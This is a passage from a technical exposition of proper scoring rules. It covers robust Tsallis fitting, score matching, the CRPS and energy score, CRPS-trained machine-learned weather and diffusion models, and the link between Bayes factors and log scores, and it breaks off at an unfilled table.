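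On new data with the same outliers, the log score fit has an expected log score of 2.31 and the Tsallis fit 3.73. On new data without outliers, their scores are 1.89 and 1.42. The robust Tsallis fit therefore does better on held-out data only if the test set is cleaner than the training set or the test score is itself robust.

The fit can also depend on how we record the outcome. Suppose one analyst fits a lognormal distribution to incomes and another fits a normal distribution to log incomes. The two models are equivalent, and the log score gives both analysts the same fit because changing the variable only adds a term that does not depend on the forecast. The Tsallis score weights observations by the density the model gives them, which changes with the variable, so the two analysts can get different fits if the model is wrong.

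### Standard errors under a wrong model

The variance formula K⁻¹JK⁻¹/n still holds for a misspecified model if we average J and K over the true distribution and evaluate them at θ_P. For the log score, J and K are generally no longer equal, so the usual likelihood standard errors can be wrong.

In the normal example, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the average of x². If the normal model were correct, the variance of this estimate would be 2 × 5.95²/n, or about 71/n. Its actual variance is about 1,467/n, because a few very large values of x² dominate the average. The usual standard error is therefore too small by a factor of 4.6. The general formula corrects the standard error, but the estimate still converges to 5.95.

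### The influence function

The *influence function* measures how much a small amount of contamination at one point moves an estimate. Replace a fraction ε of the distribution P with observations that all equal x, and let θ_ε be the new limit of the estimate. Then

IF(x) = the limit of (θ_ε − θ_P)/ε as ε approaches zero.

The new limit satisfies

(1 − ε) E[s(X, θ_ε)] + ε s(x, θ_ε) = 0.

Differentiating at ε = 0 gives K · IF(x) + s(x, θ_P) = 0, and so

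IF(x) = −K⁻¹ s(x, θ_P).

(Dawid and colleagues omit the minus sign, which does not affect the size of the influence.) If the gradient s is bounded in x, no single point can have unlimited influence, and statisticians call the estimator *B-robust*.

For the mean μ of a normal distribution with variance 1, the log score has IF(x) = x − μ, which grows without limit. For the Tsallis score with a = γ − 1,

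IF(x) = (1 + a)^(3/2) (x − μ) exp(−a(x − μ)²/2).

The influence of an observation x on the estimated mean rises until x is 1/√a standard deviations from the mean, then falls towards zero. In a sample of 100, adding an observation at 1,000 moves the maximum likelihood estimate by about 10. With γ = 2, one added observation moves the estimate by at most about 0.017, and an observation at 1,000 has almost no effect.

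Whether the influence is bounded depends on both the rule and the model. For a Bregman score built from a convex function ψ, the score's gradient contains ψ″(p_θ(x)) times the gradient of the density. Dawid and colleagues show that the estimator is B-robust (has bounded influence) if the density and its gradient are bounded and ψ″(t) stays bounded as t approaches zero. The quadratic score meets the condition on ψ″ because ψ″ = 2, but the log score does not because ψ″(t) = 1/t. For the Tsallis score, ψ″ is proportional to t^(γ−2), which is unbounded near zero when γ is below 2. But the condition is not necessary, and for the normal mean every γ above 1 gives bounded influence.

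*Robust confidence distributions from proper scoring rules* (Ruli, Ventura and Musio, 2021) shows when the Tsallis score gives bounded influence in other models. The shape parameter of a gamma distribution must be above 1, as must both parameters of a beta distribution. If one of these parameters is below 1, the density becomes infinite at an edge of the distribution's range, so observations near that edge get very large weight.

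Changing the model can also limit the influence of outliers. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) studies regression with a broad class of error distributions. Under maximum likelihood, an outlying response has bounded influence on the fitted function only if the tails of the assumed error density fall off exponentially, as those of the logistic distribution do. The normal distribution's tails fall off faster, which makes a distant observation extremely improbable unless the fitted curve moves towards it. An outlier's influence on the estimated error scale is unbounded under every distribution in the class.

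### What protection costs

The Tsallis score gives less precise estimates than maximum likelihood when the model is correct, but a few outliers can reverse this. The table shows the fitted standard deviation for the contaminated data above. It also shows n times the variance of the estimated mean when the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Fitted standard deviation | Variance of mean, clean data | Variance of mean, 5% outliers |
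|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2.44 | 1.00 | 5.95 |
| Tsallis, γ = 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Tsallis, γ = 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Tsallis, γ = 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| Tsallis, γ = 2 | 1.04 | 1.54 | 1.64 |

With γ = 1.1, the variance of the estimated mean is about 1% higher than maximum likelihood's on clean data and 81% lower on contaminated data. Increasing γ further helps little here, because the outliers are few and mostly far from the rest of the data. Outliers are harder to ignore when they are closer to the other points or more numerous.

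The influence function describes the effect of only tiny amounts of contamination. For larger amounts, statisticians use the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of bad data that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far off. *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Basu and colleagues, 2026) notes that estimators with the same influence function can differ greatly in robustness. Within a large class of divergences, the paper finds the lowest worst-case variance attainable for a required breakdown point and shows that the Tsallis score may not attain it. Most of the optimal criteria apply a nonlinear function to an average over the whole sample, so they are not sums of scores for individual observations.

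### Confidence regions with contaminated data

Dawid and colleagues repeated their simulation of nominal 95% confidence regions for a normal mean and standard deviation, this time with data from the contaminated mixture above. The table shows how often the regions contained the main group's values, 0 and 1. For comparison, they included Huber's estimator, a standard robust method that limits the influence of large errors. (Their tables label γ as λ.)

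| Method | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 65.2% | 47.5% | 35.7% |
| Tsallis ratio, γ = 1.25, chi-squared correction | 91.6% | 93.8% | 93.5% |
| Tsallis ratio, γ = 2, chi-squared correction | 88.6% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Tsallis ratio, γ = 2, average-eigenvalue correction | 97.8% | 95.9% | 95.2% |
| Tsallis Wald, γ = 2 | 91.3% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| Huber Wald | 92.5% | 91.2% | 91.5% |

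The likelihood regions get worse as the sample grows because a larger sample is more likely to include outliers. The chance of drawing nothing from the wide component is 60% with 10 observations and 21% with 30. With much more data, the regions would shrink around a standard deviation of 2.44 and almost never contain 1.

Under contamination with n = 30, the Tsallis Wald regions covered the target 90.8% to 93.1% of the time, depending on γ, compared with 93.4% to 95.2% for the corrected ratios. Dawid and colleagues describe the Wald coverage as poor, but their figures are better than that description suggests.

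The Wald regions did much worse in a linear regression with three coefficients, the same contaminated errors and an assumed error variance of 1. With γ = 2, they contained the true coefficients in essentially every simulation, so they were far too large. Regions based on the corrected Tsallis ratios contained the true coefficients 93% to 96% of the time, while coverage for the likelihood-based regions fell from 60.5% with 15 observations to 41.7% with 50.

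The likelihood regions fail for a different reason here. They are too small because they are computed with an error variance of 1, when the actual variance is 5.95. The maximum likelihood coefficients are still centred on the true ones, because the contaminated errors are symmetric around zero. In large samples, dividing the likelihood ratio by J/K, which is also 5.95 here, would restore the right coverage, but the regions would be larger than those from a robust rule.

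### Neural networks for regression

Training a regression network by least squares is maximum likelihood with normal errors, so outliers can distort it in the same way. Ghosh and Jana replaced this loss with the Tsallis score and estimated the error scale along with the network's weights. (Their parameter β is γ − 1.) In one experiment, they fitted networks with about 10,000 parameters to 800 noisy points from a wavy curve. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but some of the errors were drawn from N(2, 1) instead. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data, averaged over 1,000 data sets. A perfect fit would have an error of 0.010.

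| Training loss | No outliers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.201 | 0.410 |
| Tsallis, γ = 1.1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.116 | 0.315 |
| Tsallis, γ = 1.3 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Tsallis, γ = 2 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Tukey's estimator | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

Tukey's estimator, an older robust method that ignores very large errors, did about as well as γ = 1.3 until 30% of the data were outliers.

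Ghosh and Jana also prove that the breakdown point is 50% for 1 < γ ≤ 2 and zero for maximum likelihood. Yet with γ = 1.1 and 30% outliers, the test error was about 25 times its value on clean data. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only that the fit stays finite as the outliers move off to infinity, so the fit can still be poor when they are a moderate distance away.

On three real data sets, the best values of γ were 1.3, 1.5 and 1.3. For concrete strength, the cross-validated error fell from 14.0 with least squares to 10.9 with γ = 1.5. However, this error measure discards the 20% of test cases with the largest errors, which favours methods that fit unusual cases poorly in order to fit the rest better.

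There is no simple way to choose γ. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) lists this as a key disadvantage of such losses. In Ghosh and Jana's experiments, heavier contamination needed a larger γ, but analysts rarely know how contaminated their data are. They can instead fit the model with several values of γ and compare the results. A large change in the fit between the log score and γ = 1.25 suggests that the model does not describe some of the data.

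Residuals from the robust fit can then help find the unusual cases. In the normal example, an observation of 6 is 2.5 standard deviations from zero under the log score fit, which is not very surprising, but 5.8 under the Tsallis fit. Ghosh and Jana saw the same pattern in real data, where outliers hidden in the least-squares residuals were easy to see in the robust ones.

### Neural networks for classification

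In classification, the contamination is often in the labels. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 20% of its labels have been replaced at random by one of the other nine. An image that certainly shows a cat then has the label "cat" with probability 0.8 and each other label with probability about 0.022. A network flexible enough to represent these probabilities will converge to them under every strictly proper rule, because they are the true distribution of the recorded labels. A robust proper rule can help only if the network cannot fit the noisy distribution or if training stops before it does.

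Mean absolute error is much less sensitive to this kind of noise because it is improper. Its best forecast puts all the probability on the most common label, and randomly replacing labels usually doesn't change which label is most common. The predicted class therefore usually stays the same, but the forecast doesn't estimate how likely each label is.

In *rSDNet*, Jana and Ghosh (2026) train classifiers with S-divergences, a family with two parameters, β and λ. Setting λ to zero gives the Tsallis score with γ = 1 + β. They prove an upper limit on how much uniform label noise can raise the expected loss on clean data. The limit rises with the noise and is infinite when 90% of labels in a ten-class problem are wrong, since the labels then carry no information.

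They also prove that each S-divergence is lowest at the true class probabilities, but this does not make the training loss proper. The divergence raises the true probabilities to the power A = 1 + λ(1 − β). In training, zeros and ones replace those probabilities, and raising them to a power leaves them unchanged. Unless A = 1, the average training loss is therefore lowest at different probabilities. With β = 0.1 and λ = −0.4, for example, the best forecast for an event with probability 0.7 is about 0.78. The more probable class stays the same, so measuring accuracy would not detect the error.

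*No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (Majumdar, Deo and colleagues, 2026) compares such losses on small image transformers. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on clean labels.

| Loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | DermaMNIST | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 98.2 | 60.6 | 73.2 | 83.0 |
| S-divergence, λ = 0 | 86.2 | 52.9 | 70.8 | 82.3 |
| S-divergence, tuned | 97.9 | 55.1 | 73.3 | 84.1 |

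The paper's abstract states that S-divergence training maintains accuracy on clean data, but on CIFAR-10 the tuned version was 5.5 points worse than the log score. Results with noisy labels were mixed. The tuned loss was among the most noise-tolerant on MNIST. On DermaMNIST it had trouble converging at intermediate noise levels but was the most accurate with 40% of labels wrong. On PathMNIST the noise barely affected most losses, including the log score.

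The gradients plausibly explain the convergence problems. Suppose a binary classifier gives probability q to an event and the label is y. The gradient with respect to the network's output before the softmax is q − y for the log score and 2(q − y)q(1 − q) for the Brier score. If the label is 1 and the network gives it a probability of 0.01, the gradients are −0.99 and −0.02. The small Brier gradient is useful if the label is wrong, because the example then has little effect on training. But a correct label that the network has not yet learned produces the same gradient, so it has little effect too.

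## What can replace the likelihood when it cannot be computed?

Maximum likelihood requires the probability or density that a model assigns to each observation, and so do robust alternatives such as the Tsallis score. Many useful models do not supply it. Some give a density only up to a constant that nobody can calculate, and others produce samples but have no density formula. Proper scoring rules exist for both cases.

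### A density without its constant

Suppose a model specifies a positive function f_θ(x), so that its density is

p_θ(x) = f_θ(x)/Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ f_θ(y) dy.

The log score is then −ln f_θ(x) + ln Z(θ). The second term depends on θ, so we can't drop it, but computing it means integrating f_θ over every possible outcome. For an outcome with 100 coordinates, a grid with ten points per coordinate has 10¹⁰⁰ points.

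Aapo Hyvärinen proposed a way round this in 2005, called score matching. It replaces the density with the slope of its logarithm. For a single numerical outcome, the Hyvärinen score is

S(x, Q) = (ln q)″(x) + ½[(ln q)′(x)]²,

where the primes are derivatives with respect to x. Since ln q = ln f − ln Z and ln Z does not vary with x, the constant disappears when we differentiate. For an outcome with several coordinates, we add up the same expression over the coordinates. The rule is local, like the log score, but it uses the shape of the density at the outcome instead of its height.

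To derive the formula, start with a divergence that compares slopes:

D(P, Q) = ½ E[((ln p)′(X) − (ln q)′(X))²], with X drawn from P.

We can't compute this directly because p is unknown. Expanding the square gives

½ E[((ln p)′)²] − E[(ln p)′ (ln q)′] + ½ E[((ln q)′)²].

The first term does not depend on the forecast, and we can estimate the third from data. The middle term still contains p, but p · (ln p)′ = p′, so we can integrate by parts:

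E[(ln p)′ (ln q)′] = ∫ p′(x) (ln q)′(x) dx = [p(x) (ln q)′(x)] − ∫ p(x) (ln q)″(x) dx.

If the bracket is zero at both ends of the range, the divergence becomes

D(P, Q) = E[(ln q)″ + ½((ln q)′)²] + ½ E[((ln p)′)²].

The first expectation is S(P, Q), and the second term is minus the entropy. The divergence is never negative. For densities that are positive everywhere, it is zero only if ln p and ln q have the same slope at every point, which makes q a multiple of p. Since both integrate to one, they are equal. The Hyvärinen score is therefore strictly proper for such densities.

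For a normal forecast with mean μ and variance v, the slope of the log density is −(x − μ)/v and its second derivative is −1/v, so

S(x, Q) = −1/v + (x − μ)²/(2v²).

For a normal model, minimising the total Hyvärinen score over a data set gives the sample mean and the average squared deviation from it, the same estimates as maximum likelihood. But the Hyvärinen score penalises underestimates of the variance more heavily relative to overestimates than the log score does. If the true variance is 1, the Hyvärinen score penalises a forecast of 0.5 four times as much as a forecast of 2 (0.5 against 0.125), while the log score penalises it only about 1.6 times as much.

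The normal distribution has a known constant, so it doesn't need this method. A density proportional to exp(−x²/2 − θx⁴), with θ ≥ 0, is a better example, because its integral has no elementary formula. The total Hyvärinen score is a quadratic function of θ, and its minimum is

θ̂ = (3Σx² − Σx⁴)/(4Σx⁶).

This takes one pass through the data. For standard normal data, x² averages 1 and x⁴ averages 3, so θ̂ approaches the correct value, 0.

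Derivatives don't exist for discrete outcomes, but conditional probabilities can still avoid the normalising constant. For a model of black-and-white images with 10 by 10 pixels, that constant is a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ images, or about 10³⁰. Dawid and Musio describe a "pseudo score" that scores each pixel's distribution given all the other pixels and adds the results. Each of the 100 conditional distributions has only two outcomes, so it is easy to normalise. With the log score, this method is called pseudo-likelihood. Dawid and Musio point out that it is a proper scoring rule in its own right, though statisticians have usually treated it as an approximation to the likelihood.

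### Where slopes mislead

The integration by parts requires p(x)(ln q)′(x) to vanish at the ends of the range. For normal distributions it does, because the density falls much faster than the slope grows. (Waghmare and Ziegel require the slope itself to vanish, which would exclude even the normal.)

The condition fails for the exponential distribution, whose density is θe^(−θx) for x > 0, because the density jumps at x = 0 and the boundary term there is not zero. The log density has slope −θ and no curvature, so the Hyvärinen score is θ²/2 whatever the outcome, and minimizing it always gives the estimate θ = 0. A modified rule for positive outcomes multiplies the slopes by x before comparing them, which removes the boundary term. The score becomes −2θx + θ²x²/2, and the estimate becomes 2Σx/Σx², which approaches the true value as the sample grows.

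Score matching also works poorly when the data form separate clusters. Suppose half of the outcomes come from a normal distribution centred on −5 and half from one centred on 5, both with variance 1. A forecast has the right clusters but gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Within each cluster, the log density has almost exactly the right slope, because changing a cluster's probability multiplies the density there by a constant. The error affects the slope only near zero, where there are almost no data. The Hyvärinen divergence is therefore only about 0.000008, compared with 0.51 for the log score. Score matching is strictly proper here, but it could not detect the mistake in any realistic sample. The drop in efficiency to 7% in the time-series simulations described earlier is a milder example of the same trade-off, in which a rule that is easier to compute can use less of the information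 in the data.

### From score matching to diffusion models

For a neural network with many outputs, the second derivatives are expensive too. *Denoising score matching* avoids them by adding noise to the data. Let Y = X + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and let m be the density of Y. Differentiating m gives

(ln m)′(y) = (E[X | Y = y] − y)/σ².

The slope of the noisy log density therefore depends only on the average clean value behind each noisy one. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains that this average is also the best denoiser under squared error. For example, if X is standard normal and σ = 1, the best guess for X is y/2, and the formula gives a slope of −y/2. This is correct because Y is normal with variance 2.

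We can train a network r(y) to recover clean data from noisy data, then estimate the slope of the noisy log-density as (r(y) − y)/σ². The network's expected squared error is the sum of a part that no network can remove and 2σ⁴ times the Hyvärinen divergence between the noisy density and the network's estimate of it. Minimising an ordinary regression loss therefore minimises a proper score, without computing second derivatives or a normalising constant.

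The result describes the noisy data, which differ from the clean data if σ is large. Diffusion models, the standard method for generating images, deal with this by training at many noise levels. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it in steps. High noise levels also help when the data form separate clusters. In the example above, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 makes the clusters overlap and raises the Hyvärinen divergence of the mistaken forecast from 0.000008 to about 0.006.

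### Scoring samples

Other models turn random noise z into a possible outcome, g_θ(z). A weather model might take today's weather and a random vector and return one possible version of tomorrow's. Drawing samples is easy, but finding the density requires inverting g_θ and computing how much it stretches or shrinks volume. If the noise has fewer coordinates than the outcome, the samples lie in a thin slice of the outcome space and the model has no density.

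The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) works with samples. For a numerical outcome x and a forecast with cumulative distribution F,

S(x, Q) = ∫ (F(t) − 1[x ≤ t])² dt,

where the indicator is 1 if x ≤ t and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most t", added up over all thresholds t. Its divergence is the integral of (F_P − F_Q)², which is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

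The CRPS can also be written as

S(x, Q) = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. To see that this is the same formula, note that |a − b| counts the thresholds between a and b. Hence E|X − x| is the integral of F − 2F · 1[x ≤ t] + 1[x ≤ t], and ½E|X − X′| is the integral of F(1 − F). Subtracting leaves the square.

The first term penalises samples that are far from the outcome. On its own it would be improper, because the best forecast would put all its probability on the median. The second term rewards spread by exactly enough to make the score proper.

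With m samples, Waghmare and Ziegel give the unbiased estimate

(1/m) Σ |X_i − x| − 1/(2m(m − 1)) Σ |X_i − X_j|,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. Meteorologists call it the *fair* CRPS. It is tempting to divide by m² instead of m(m − 1), treating the samples as the whole forecast, but that makes the reward for spread too small. The effect on training can be severe. De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules*, work out the best normal forecast when the spread term is multiplied by a factor λ. For the CRPS, its variance is 1/(2/λ² − 1) times the true one. Dividing by m² with two samples gives λ = ½, so the fitted standard deviation is only 38% of the correct value. With 50 samples it is 96%.

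### One training step

With two samples, the fair CRPS is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer sample. A model can't exploit this by always placing one sample very low and the other very high, because it has to draw them independently from the same distribution. If it spreads its samples too widely, both will often land far from the outcome on the same side.

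Suppose a model has the form g(z) = a + bz, where z is standard normal noise. Its two parameters start at a = 0 and b = 1, and the observed outcome is 3.

We draw two noise values, say −0.5 and 1, which give the samples −0.5 and 1. The loss is ½(3.5 + 2) − ½(1.5) = 2, which is the distance from the outcome 3 to the nearer sample. With the noise values fixed, the loss near this point is 3 − a − b, so its slope is −1 in both parameters. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves a to 0.1 and b to 1.1. The same noise would now give the samples −0.45 and 1.2, with a loss of 1.8. The next step uses a new outcome and new noise.

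A neural network trains the same way, with millions of parameters in place of a and b and a separate CRPS for each output. The gradient passes through the samples back into the weights, so the method never needs a density. Unlike a generative adversarial network, it also doesn't need a second network, the discriminator, to evaluate the samples.

### How the CRPS differs from the log score

The CRPS rewards forecasts for putting probability close to the outcome. In the earlier example, two forecasts for a 20-degree day had the same log score. The CRPS is 0.405 degrees for the one concentrated on 19 to 21 degrees and 8.1 degrees for the one concentrated on 0 and 40. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error.

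The CRPS is also less sensitive to outliers than the log score. Under a standard normal forecast, moving the outcome from 10 to 20 raises the log score from 50.9 to 200.9, but raises the CRPS only from 9.4 to 19.4. When we fit a normal distribution, the gradient of the CRPS with respect to the mean and standard deviation is bounded, which limits the influence of any single observation.

We can use the methods of the previous two sections to compare minimum-CRPS fits with the alternatives. The middle columns show how much larger the variance of each estimate is than under maximum likelihood when the data are normal. The last column shows the fitted standard deviation when 5% of the data have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

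| Rule | Variance factor, mean | Variance factor, standard deviation | Fit with 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| Tsallis, γ = 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| CRPS | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

The CRPS loses little precision for the mean but more for the spread, and it removes most of the outliers' effect. The Tsallis score does better on the last two columns but requires a density and a choice of γ.

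Waghmare and Ziegel credit Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues with the first minimum-CRPS fit of a parametric family, in 2005. Gneiting's group corrected weather ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same period, by fitting normal distributions whose means and variances depended on the ensemble. Judging by the table, minimum-CRPS fitting should beat maximum likelihood when a few forecast errors are very large.

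The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, so cases with high variance dominate its average. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 degree at one weather station and 10 degrees at another. Forecaster A is right at the first station but overstates the standard deviation by 50% at the second. Forecaster B overstates it by 100% at the first station and is right at the second. The table shows each forecaster's extra expected score, summed over both stations.

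| Rule | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.279 | 0.092 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.053 | 0.137 |
| Log score | 0.128 | 0.318 |

David Bolin and Jonas Wallin proposed the scaled CRPS in 2023 to remove this dependence on scale. With lower scores better, it is

S(x, Q) = E|X − x| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The scaled CRPS comes from taking the logarithm of the CRPS's entropy and applying the tangent construction, which keeps it proper because the logarithm of a positive concave function is concave. Changing the units adds the same constant to every forecast's score, as with the log score. The ordinary CRPS is the better choice when a one-degree temperature error matters equally at every station, while the scaled CRPS makes more sense when differences in variance between stations are only a nuisance.

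### Several outcomes at once

The energy score extends the CRPS to vectors by replacing the absolute value with a distance:

S(x, Q) = E‖X − x‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β, with 0 < β < 2.

It is strictly proper for distributions in which ‖X‖^β has a finite mean. The estimate from m samples has the same form as before. At β = 2 it reduces to the squared error of the forecast mean, which is proper but depends only on the mean of the forecast distribution.

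The energy score can detect a wrong correlation, but only weakly. Suppose two outcomes are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. With β = 1, the true distribution has an expected energy score of 0.843, and a forecast that treats the outcomes as independent has 0.868, only 3% worse. The log score's expected penalty for the same mistake is 0.51 nats. If the outcomes were instead independent and the forecast had one mean wrong by a third of a standard deviation, the energy score's penalty would be about the same, but the log score's would be only 0.056 nats.

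This is because the energy score depends on a distribution only through average distances. Correlation changes the shape of a cloud of points but not their average squared distance from the centre. In this example, a correlation of 0.8 lowers the average distance only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.19.

The *variogram score* targets such errors by comparing the difference between each pair of outcomes with its expected value under the forecast. With squared differences, the true distribution in the example has an expected score of 0.32, and the forecast of independence has 2.88. However, the variogram score is not strictly proper, because adding 10 to every coordinate of the forecast leaves the differences, and so the score, unchanged.

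An alternative that takes less computation for long vectors is to add up the CRPS of each coordinate. This sum does not depend on the correlation between coordinates, so its success in weather forecasting is surprising.

### Weather models trained on the CRPS

The first machine-learned weather models minimised squared error. When a storm's position is uncertain, the best forecast under squared error is a blurred average of the possible storms, so these models lose small-scale detail at longer ranges. Ensembles built from them also tend to have too little spread.

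In *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS*, Alexe, Lang and colleagues describe how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tried two alternatives to the likelihood on the same neural architecture. One version was a diffusion model, and the other drew four samples and minimised the fair CRPS. At a resolution of about 110 km, both took about the same amount of computation to train and produced skilful forecasts with realistic detail. The diffusion version needed much more computation to run, since it called the network 20 times, once per denoising step, for each 12 hours of forecast.

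Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, developed the second version further. They found that if every sample but one equals the outcome, the last sample can take any value without changing the fair CRPS. Low-precision arithmetic makes such ties more likely. To fix this, they used a weighted average of 95% fair CRPS and 5% of the version that divides by m². With two samples, this multiplies the spread term by 0.975. By De Bortoli and colleagues' formula, the best normal forecast is then about 5% too narrow, which is a small error to accept for a stable loss.

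Lang and colleagues trained a model with 229 million parameters on weather from 1979 to 2017, then fine-tuned it on more recent data. They compared its 50-member forecasts with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. Their model scored 5–20% better for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, although the physics-based model had a finer grid. Its forecasts were often worse at altitudes of around 16 km and above, which they attribute to the low weights they gave those levels in the loss. Modelers have to choose such weights because the CRPS of each variable is in that variable's units.

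The ensemble was also too widely spread for some variables, the opposite of what the loss would suggest. The likely cause was the starting conditions, which ECMWF had perturbed to suit the less accurate physics-based model. The CRPS-trained model went into daily operation in July 2025. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that it was more accurate than diffusion-based models in tests, but they give no figures.

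*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compares two Google DeepMind models in more detail. GenCast, a diffusion model, was the first machine-learned system to clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN, which the paper introduces, is trained to minimise the fair CRPS from two samples at each location. The paper tests both models on weather from 2023, with 56 ensemble members each.

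| Measure | Average improvement of FGN over GenCast |
|---|---|
| CRPS at single locations | 6.5% |
| Error of the ensemble mean | 5.8% |
| CRPS of regional averages | 8.7% |
| CRPS of regional maxima | 7.5% |
| CRPS of wind speed, from two wind components | 4.8% |

FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and produced forecasts eight times as fast. Its predictions of tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead were roughly as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead.

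FGN and GenCast differed in size as well as loss. FGN combined four networks of about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast had 57 million in total. But Alet and colleagues report that an FGN reduced to a single network of GenCast's width and depth also beat GenCast in almost every comparison. Comparing the models by CRPS also favours FGN, because it was trained on the CRPS. The cyclone tracks are better evidence, because FGN was not trained on them.

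The results for regional averages and wind speed are harder to explain, because these quantities depend on correlations that the training loss ignores. A separate model for each location could minimise this loss and still produce nonsensical weather maps. Alet and colleagues suggest that the architecture prevents this. FGN turns a single random vector with 32 coordinates into about 87 million outputs, using the same weights across the globe. With so little randomness, the easiest way to get every location right may be to model how the locations vary together. They offer this explanation as speculation, and FGN's forecasts still contained some faint honeycomb patterns that match its internal grid.

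### Combining scoring rules with diffusion

A diffusion model needs many steps because its denoiser returns an average. Suppose the data are −3 or 3 with equal probability. Given pure noise, the best prediction under squared error is 0, which never occurs in the data. Small steps avoid this problem because each removes only a little noise before the network predicts again.

De Bortoli and colleagues instead trained the denoiser to draw a sample from the distribution of possible clean data. They gave it an extra random input and replaced squared error with the energy score, averaged over noise levels. In the example, the network should return −3 half the time and 3 the other half, so a single step is enough. Setting β = 2 and λ, the factor on the spread term, to 0 recovers the usual diffusion loss, so varying λ moves between the two methods.

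De Bortoli and colleagues tested this on four image collections, measuring quality by how closely the features of generated images matched those of real ones. With few denoising steps, the strictly proper version (λ = 1) beat standard diffusion, by about threefold for models given information about the desired image and 1.5-fold for models without it. With many steps, standard diffusion was better. They suspect this is because the sampled guesses add noise at each step and the errors build up. Values of λ between 0 and 1 did well with many steps, even though they make the score improper and the guesses too similar to each other. In a robot-control task, including the spread term likewise helped with 2 or 16 steps and slightly hurt with 50.

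The method also takes longer to train, because the network has to produce several samples for each example. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) reports a slowdown of 1.3 to 7 times.

The same idea has since returned to weather forecasting. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, found that CRPS-trained models overfit when they had to predict three or five days ahead in one step. To address this, they also gave the network the true future weather mixed with a random amount of noise during training, and kept the fair CRPS as the loss. When forecasting, the network receives pure noise instead and produces each sample in one pass. The table shows the normalised CRPS of a small model with FGN's architecture.

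| Forecast | CRPS alone | CRPS with noisy hints |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, one step | 0.0581 | 0.0577 |
| 3 days, one step | 0.1868 | 0.1692 |
| 3 days, six 12-hour steps | 0.1420 | 0.1419 |

The hints improved the single three-day step by 9.4%, but six ordinary 12-hour steps were more accurate than the single step with or without hints, and adding hints to the six steps made almost no difference. In larger models the benefit was smaller but widespread. Hints lowered the CRPS for 94% of the combinations of variable and lead time in MOSAIC, a global model that Park and colleagues trained from scratch, and for 82% in U-Cast, which used hints only in a brief final stage of training.

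Park and colleagues also list published results for GenCast, whose set-up differed from theirs. GenCast had the lowest CRPS on six of nine combinations of variable and lead time, although it was not trained on the CRPS. Training on the evaluation score therefore does not guarantee the best value of that score, because architecture, data and resolution also matter.

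## How do Bayesian and frequentist inference share one scoring theory?

In the expected score S(P, Q), a frequentist reads P as the distribution that produces the data, and a Bayesian reads it as someone's belief about an unseen outcome. The two readings lead to different forecasts. Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten. A frequentist who minimises the total score over those tosses gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next one. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes beliefs about the unknown probability of heads, θ, before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the *posterior*, which describes beliefs afterwards. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior mean is 8/12, so the Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.667.

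A Bayesian who trusts the model makes the same forecast under every strictly proper rule. Since S(P, Q) is linear in P, averaging S(P_θ, Q) over the posterior gives S(P̄, Q), where P̄ is the *predictive distribution*, the posterior average of the P_θ. For every strictly proper rule, this expected score is lowest at Q = P̄. The frequentist estimate can change with the rule, as it did for the 100 pairs of tosses. The choice of rule matters to the Bayesian when comparing several models.

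### Bayes factors are differences in log scores

A Bayesian model M consists of a density p(x | θ) and a prior π(θ). Before seeing any data, it forecasts them with the density

p_M(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) π(θ) dθ,

which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. The *Bayes factor* for model A against model B is p_A(x)/p_B(x), and multiplying the prior odds on A by it gives the posterior odds. Its logarithm is

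ln p_A(x) − ln p_B(x) = S(x, P_B) − S(x, P_A),

where S is the log score. The log Bayes factor is therefore the amount by which A's forecast of the data scored better than B's.

The chain rule splits each log score into the scores of one-step-ahead forecasts. For example, suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails. Model A assumes the coin is fair. Model B starts with a uniform prior on θ, the probability of heads, and updates its forecast after each toss.

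| Toss | A's probability for the result | B's probability for the result | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
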